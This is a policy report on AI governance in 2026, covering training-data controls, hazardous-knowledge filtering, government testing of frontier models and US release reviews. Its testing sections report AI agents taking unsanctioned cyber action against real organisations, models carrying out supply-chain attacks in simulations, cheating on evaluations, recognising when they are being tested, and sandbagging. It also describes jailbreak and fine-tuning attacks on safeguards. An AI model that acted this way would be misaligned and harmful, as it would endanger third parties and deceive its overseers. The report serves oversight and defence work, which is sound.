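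Anything a state publishes openly is also available to the largest companies, which need not give anything back. A data commons is meant to solve this by having a community own or manage a collection under rules it sets itself. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems that communities had shared successfully for generations. These systems tended to have clear boundaries, rules about who contributes, monitoring, and penalties that increase with the offence. He notes that copying a dataset does not use it up, but somebody has to do the work of curating, documenting and hosting it.

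Such a commons can take several legal forms. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and has a legal duty to the people it describes. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation, as they do in a credit union. Either could charge large developers and give local researchers free access. Limits on access are hard to enforce, however. Fish stocks can recover after a member breaks the rules, but if one member leaks a dataset, the community can never again exclude anyone from it.

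Health and administrative records are a better basis for steering because most of them have never left public control. Researchers can train a model on the records inside a secure computing environment, without taking copies away, and officials check what comes out. When the records are spread across many hospitals, federated learning lets each hospital train a copy of the model on its own records and send only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Officials still have to check the finished model because it may have memorised individual records.

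Under the European Health Data Space, an EU law that will apply to most research using health records from 2029, a public body will issue permits that determine who may train AI on the records and for what purpose. The law forbids uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums. This gives officials real control over the direction of AI, at least in medicine, but they also need public trust. England's health service let researchers train a model called Foresight on records covering 57 million people, but paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that the data had been collected for research on COVID-19.

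### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Governments worried about biological weapons might want developers to remove certain knowledge from the training data. This would be most valuable for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out most safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples).

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They first listed technical terms from 24,453 biology papers related to biological threats. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of all documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, had a small language model check the flagged documents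 and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology, using facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. On the harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

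The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. That attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which cost perhaps $100 to rent, so a determined attacker could afford much more training.

Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the researchers supplied a hazardous passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, did prevent this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may offer little extra help to someone who can find the right passage, since that person could simply read it. They also tried teaching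 the models false biology, with no clear benefit.

The experiment used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, over four thousand times less than a run at California's threshold, so the result may not hold for larger models, though later work is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering worked better as models grew. Their largest model, which had only 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

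The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists data filtering as a possible safety measure. Filtering takes less than 1% of training compute, so a government could require it without slowing developers. Defining what to remove is harder. Biologists working on vaccines need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. The overlap is worse in cybersecurity, because a model trained without any information about how software fails will write code poorly.

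### Do developers still need human text?

Most of these rules matter only while developers depend on text that other people wrote. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text worth training on was about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for some repeated training on the same text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

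A rough calculation shows how much scaling that stock allows. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and the counting rule from the first section gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 18 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion would be enough for 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would go from 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in about three and a half years. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range give two and five years. Many developers would reach the limit sooner because they use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

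Developers have two substitutes for human text. Without them, this scarcity would strengthen governments and publishers, because unpublished collections would become more valuable each year. One substitute is synthetic data. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had used an AI model to rewrite factual texts in ten ways. A model trained once on each rewritten version scored 29% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 24% for a model trained ten times on the original. Rewriting extends the supply of text but adds no new facts. Models also get worse over successive generations if they are trained only on earlier models' output, although mixing in human text largely prevents this.

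The other substitute is learning from tasks that a computer can check, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to check the answers, but nobody has to write the solutions. Copyright and privacy law place few limits on such training. It works best in mathematics and programming, where it contributes most directly to further AI research.

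Control over training data is therefore weakening fastest as a policy tool where governments worried about the speed of AI would most want to use it. It remains more effective where programs cannot check the answers and the facts exist in only a few places, as with patient records, local news and smaller languages. Developers also pay experts to write problems and grade answers. Developers own this material from the start, so publishers cannot withhold it, but disclosure laws can still require developers to describe it.

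## What does a government need in order to test frontier models itself?

A government can learn little about what a model can do from a list of its training data. Officials must either rely on the developer's tests or run their own. Britain runs its tests through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation in the science ministry. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI until 2026. In the EU, testing is the responsibility of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

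### Getting access

Anyone can test a released model by sending it requests and reading the replies. This costs little, but it can underestimate the model's abilities, because a model that refuses to write hacking software may still be able to write it. Testers therefore want access, before release, to a version without safeguards, while the developer can still fix the problems they find. For some work they also need the model's weights (its parameters) to examine its internal processing or train it further.

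CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since updated their agreements, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

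Holding a model's weights is much harder than testing it remotely, because a foreign intelligence service might steal them. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for the tests. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, renting 512 chips would cost about $9 million a year, nearly as much as CAISSI's entire funding from Congress. But rented chips would not be safe enough. The memo calls for a site that has no outside network connection and can resist attack by another state, and argues that the centre could not responsibly hold weights without one. It estimates that setting up an enlarged centre with such a site would cost $155–275 million.

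Developers benefit from cooperating because a government tester may find a fault before a criminal does. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. The attack worked even on the best-defended systems. But a company that dislikes its test results can stop cooperating. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model when the developer's documents don't answer its questions.

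### Turning a threat into a test

Testers start by describing who might cause harm and how. Suppose a criminal has got into one computer on a company's network and wants to control the rest. The testers break the attack into steps and build a network in which a model can try them. UK AISI uses one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. It also sets narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty, according to its comparison of open-weight and closed models. The narrow tasks help show which skills a model lacks, and the network tests whether it can combine its skills over a long operation.

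Governments have their clearest advantage over private testers when the subject is secret. A company cannot judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct if none of its staff are allowed to know the answer. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that state evaluators have a unique ability to bring national security information into their tests. CAISSI could get some of this expertise from other agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects it to build tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

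Testing a model's hacking ability also requires an environment where the model can't harm anyone. UK AISI learned this in 2026, when it found that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). UK AISI had also tightened the security of its test environment by then. A public tester therefore needs security engineers as well as AI researchers, and it needs more of those engineers as models become more capable.

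The software is the cheapest part of testing frontier models. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its toolkit for building and scoring tests, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 it added an engineering playbook on the rest of the infrastructure, such as systems for isolating untrusted code and recording every request to a model.

### Drawing out the best performance

A model rarely shows all it can do on the first attempt, so testers try different instructions, connect it to tools such as a program for running code, and let it work for longer. They call this elicitation. Criminals and spies will put in the same effort, so testers who put in less will understate the danger.

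Most tests cap the compute a model may use. UK AISI found that raising the cap changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move, which fits Ord's estimate that extra inference compute can substitute for a good deal of pretraining. A score therefore depends on the compute budget as well as the model, so two agencies with different compute budgets can reach different conclusions about the same model.

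The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, is an example of a quick evaluation. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with at most 100 million tokens for each. K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

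On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 scored 32%. It never made the target run code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so these figures show the models' full capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

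### Reading transcripts and comparing models with people

A test score can be too high or too low, so someone has to read the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did. IFP notes that this can mean reading hundreds of pages for a single test. The reader checks whether the model solved the problem as intended or merely tried every possibility, and whether a failure was due to the model or to a flawed question. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove, counting that as a successful attack would overstate its hacking skill. UK AISI has released tools that help people search transcripts and check their interpretations, but judging a subtle case still takes someone who knows both AI and the subject of the test.

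Scores are also hard to interpret until testers compare them with human performance. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a different task that might take an expert about 12 hours. The task was to work out how a finished program operates.

For biology, it is often more useful to compare people with AI to people without it. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model, and measure how much better that group does, which is called uplift. These trials come closer to the real danger than a written test does, but they need volunteers, laboratory space and time, and a developer may have released its next model before the results arrive. CAISSI has published draft guidance on measuring uplift, and NIST is accepting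 comments on it until February 2027.

### What a result can establish

A model that completes an attack can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it, though it may not be able to do the same in other settings. The Last Ones has no human defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path that its designers built in. K3's one success shows that it can take over a small, poorly defended network once someone has let it in, but not that it could break into a bank.

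A failure establishes much less. If a model fails n times in a row, testers can find the highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result by solving:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, a full attempt at the scenario The Last Ones would cost up to $200, so testing one model 300 times would cost up to $60,000. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions and tools that the testers had tried.

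All of this assumes the model behaves as it would outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

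A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI tried ten ways of detecting this in an exercise where one team trained models to underperform and another tried to catch them. The most reliable remedy was to train a suspect model briefly on correct answers, which restored its hidden ability. This requires permission to train the model, which many testers do not have.

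A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether it obeys its limits when nobody seems to be watching. If the model has worked out that it is being watched, its good behaviour proves little. Bad behaviour is more informative, though not conclusive, because a model might act more recklessly if it thinks it is in a simulation. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI would be unwise to dismiss this finding because the attacks were simulated.

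### Reporting, and what each step requires

The testers then decide who sees the results. The developer needs the details to fix its model, and ministers need a judgement they can act on. The public can use a report only if it includes the conditions of the test. The K3 assessment does this fairly well. It states the token limit and how the simulated network was unrealistic, and warns that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark.

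| Step | Staff | Compute | Security clearance | Company cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Lawyers, security engineers | Little for remote testing; 128–512 chips to host a model | For classified sites | Essential, unless the law compels access or the weights are public |
| Choosing threats | Specialists in hacking, biology and weapons | Little | For weapons and intelligence material | Helpful |
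| Drawing out performance | AI engineers | Most of the total | Depends on the threat | A version without safeguards |
| Reading transcripts | AI engineers and subject specialists | Some, if AI helps with the reading | Depends on the threat | Complete records, including the model's reasoning |
| Comparing with people | Trial organisers, paid experts, volunteers | Little | Sometimes | Continued access during the trial |
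| Reporting | Senior scientists and officials | None | To decide what must stay secret | Time to correct errors and fix faults |

The need for specialists with security clearance is probably the hardest to meet, because few people understand both frontier AI and a field such as pathogen research, and companies pay them well. Private evaluators can do much of the engineering, but they cannot easily supply the classified knowledge.

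### Three public testers

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year from Congress | About €9 million offered to outside testers in 2025, besides its own staff |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Fewer than 30, if the appropriation pays for them all | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
| Access | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release | Can demand it by law since August 2026 |
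| Published results | Frequent, on named models | Few since June 2026 | Mainly rules and guidance |

UK AISI is the strongest of the three in everything except legal power. Besides its budget, it has priority access to the government's research supercomputers, a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. In December 2025 it published its first report on trends, drawing on two years of tests, and it has since published results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of its findings are directly relevant to other policies. For example, it found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. That finding would help officials judge how much time an export control gains.

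The EU AI Office, by contrast, can require a company to open its model, but it needs contractors for much of the testing, and most of its staff have other work, such as drafting guidance. All three share methods through a network of public bodies from ten members, in which they take part directly or through their governments. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the good practice for automated testing that the network has agreed on.

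### What CAISSI's budget can buy

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ depending on whether they include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. The lower figure is a better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan runs out.

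IFP's cost model starts from a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. That makes about $350,000 per employee, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computers. The model then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute:

budget = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

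| Yearly budget | Staff, if it all went on pay | Staff, after other costs | Left for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 28 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million (with half of the loan) | 42 | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million (House bill) | 57 | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million (IFP's "limited" centre) | 74 | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (IFP's "equipped" centre) | 240 | 185 | $5.7 million |

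The compute column shows $0.7 million under the present appropriation, which would pay for only eleven of the $60,000 test series described above. With $5.7 million, the centre could rent about 325 chips all year. That is within the range the FAS memo recommends, but it would not include the memo's secure site.

IFP's limited centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little time for work with industry or other countries. Its equipped centre could do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The cost model is rough, and IFP admits that applying one salary to everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. An $84 million centre would still cost about as much as UK AISI, though the US has a far larger budget than the UK.

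The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of IFP's limited centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the sum was too small and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

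A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. But it would also override state AI laws to an extent that most Democrats oppose, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The money could come without a new law, because NIST's leaders, as IFP points out, have wide discretion over most of a $1.1 billion account for its laboratories. Equipping CAISI would take less than 8% of that account.

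### Independence from companies and from the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Whatever the reason, the case shows a difficulty for governments, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

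CAISSI's official role adds to the difficulty. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, so it has to stay on good terms with the firms whose products it tests. Those firms can also refuse it access, which gives it a reason to be tactful. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but that does not prove undue influence, because a developer with a sound product benefits from an honest outside test.

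The more immediate worry is political. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

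That story also says the centre has stopped publishing its research, which is a slight overstatement. The K3 assessment came out six weeks after the reported order, and the centre has since issued guidance on AI incidents and its draft on uplift. The main loss to the public is the regular flow of test reports. Khanna complained in particular that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and the K3 assessment covers only hacking.

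Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers. But secrecy keeps useful warnings from banks, hospitals and researchers. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible, partly because CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

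Critics fear that a White House eager to please the technology industry could soften or suppress the centre's findings. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Others see an advantage in the move, since an office close to the president may get more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. The FAS memo, written before the move, proposed giving the director a direct line to the president and the power to put urgent warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

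So far CAISSI has moved closer to the White House without gaining much from it. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April 2026, but by November it still had a $10 million appropriation and no permanent director. Budgets change slowly, so more money may still come.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still report openly. UK AISI belongs to a ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI, yet it publishes regularly and disclosed its own agents' misconduct. But it can do this only as long as ministers allow it. A law could protect CAISSI better by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish a summary of each evaluation, with a classified annex where necessary. The president could then receive warnings first but couldn't keep them from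 everyone else.

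## Can testing become a condition of release?

CAISSI can warn people about a model, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. A licensing system could, because a company would need official permission before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a new medicine. No American statute requires a licence for a new AI model. Yet in June 2026 the US government made one developer withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold one back.

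### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and withheld it from the general public. President Trump had taken office promising to free the AI industry from regulation. But by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

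Trump planned to sign an order on such models on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried a voluntary review could become licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without it, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

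Trump signed a revised AI order on 2 June. It cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out how the review should work. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Because that release is limited, the public may wait longer than 30 days. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

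Trump cited only his general authority as president, and he needed little more because he was instructing federal agencies and inviting companies to join a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to join, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the dangers.

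A 30-day wait would hardly slow AI. If every release came a month late, the models available to the public would improve at the same rate, one month behind, and developers could keep using their new models internally. At the trend rate from the first section, capability rises by about 0.05 units in a month, a quarter of the 0.2-unit spread among the ten leading models of late 2025. A review affects the speed of AI only if officials can prolong it or refuse the release.

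### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions had become necessary.

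Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

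The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct, and a senior official told Fox Business that the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Next Web (2026) traces the affair to security concerns that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the Treasury Secretary.

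Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The problem was that nobody had agreed what result would be good enough. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. The automated attack UK AISI published in February supports this, since it got through even the best-defended systems.

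Later in June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he said that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the department then lifted the remaining controls. Both models returned on 1 July, after Fable's customers had been without it for 19 days.

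### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also underlies the chip controls. The Act's regulations allow the Commerce Department to privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to chip companies, usually about specific customers in China. No previous letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

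The legal basis was weak in two places, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet he restricted people of every foreign nationality. Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it to that person. Fable's customers type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has said that potential access is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Its November rule on remote access, described in the second section, therefore controls the chips rather than their rental.

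The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access could copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, but the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

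A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Judges rarely rule on an order that the government has withdrawn, so the return of the models made a decision on these questions less likely.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. Under Lutnick's letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable to attack American hospitals. The recall prevented this only because Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

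### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Next Web counts roughly 20 partners and calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, so the public launch was delayed by at least 12 days. OpenAI did not mention a legal order, and a request needs no legal basis if the company agrees to it. But when OpenAI agreed, it had just seen the government shut down a rival's best products.

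Officials finished the framework required by the June order on schedule, in a document dated 31 July, and briefed the leading companies soon afterwards. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and that it does not apply to open models after their release. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Semafor pointed out that smaller developers cannot easily decide whether to join if officials have not briefed them.

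Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

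On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found. Its list of them is informative all the same. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- **The framework** has seven pages. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- **The legal authority** appears only in a draft executive order from May, which the government withheld as privileged.
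- **The other 28 records** are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners cleared to use a model before its release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes commitments to technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

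The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five commitments requires a company to wait for their findings before a release.

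The Accord consists only of promises by the companies and has no basis in statute. Consumer law may give those promises some force, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception.

### Is this licensing?

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What a company risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's general authority over agencies | No stated penalty |
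| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | None that OpenAI mentioned | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's models were still under controls |
| Framework, 31 July | Withheld | Unknown |
| Accord, 29 September | None | Perhaps a claim of deception, for a company that signed and then broke its word |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together create a licensing system, though no single step does. In its view, the government now sets the standards and decides who gets a new model early and when the public may have it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) similarly describes case-by-case interventions that shape the industry without clear rules. An AI executive quoted by The Next Web called the result "a de facto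 European-style licensing regime".

Only Anthropic received a legal order, and it lasted only 19 days. If the framework is as voluntary as its title suggests, a company could still refuse to take part, and the 2 June order gives officials no power to punish it. However, the 28 withheld messages suggest that officials kept approving individual customers for months after the June disputes, so "licensing" is a fair description of the limited release that comes first. While the framework stays secret, it is impossible to tell whether a developer also needs approval to launch to the public.

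### Discretion, speech and the Supreme Court

Critics object most to how much power this gives a few officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the statute people normally use to challenge an agency in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the Act, but not simply that the decision was unreasonable.

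The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly approve its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February, and in August a federal judge found its attempts to punish the company unlawful (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes the phrase "illegal and baseless"). After that ruling, it is reasonable to want more than an official's assurance that a restriction is about safety.

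Licensing may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

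The law on AI is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The government could also argue that it is restricting a model's ability to break into computers, not the ideas it expresses. That defence would fail if officials made approval depend on a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress fears they might do this in secret.

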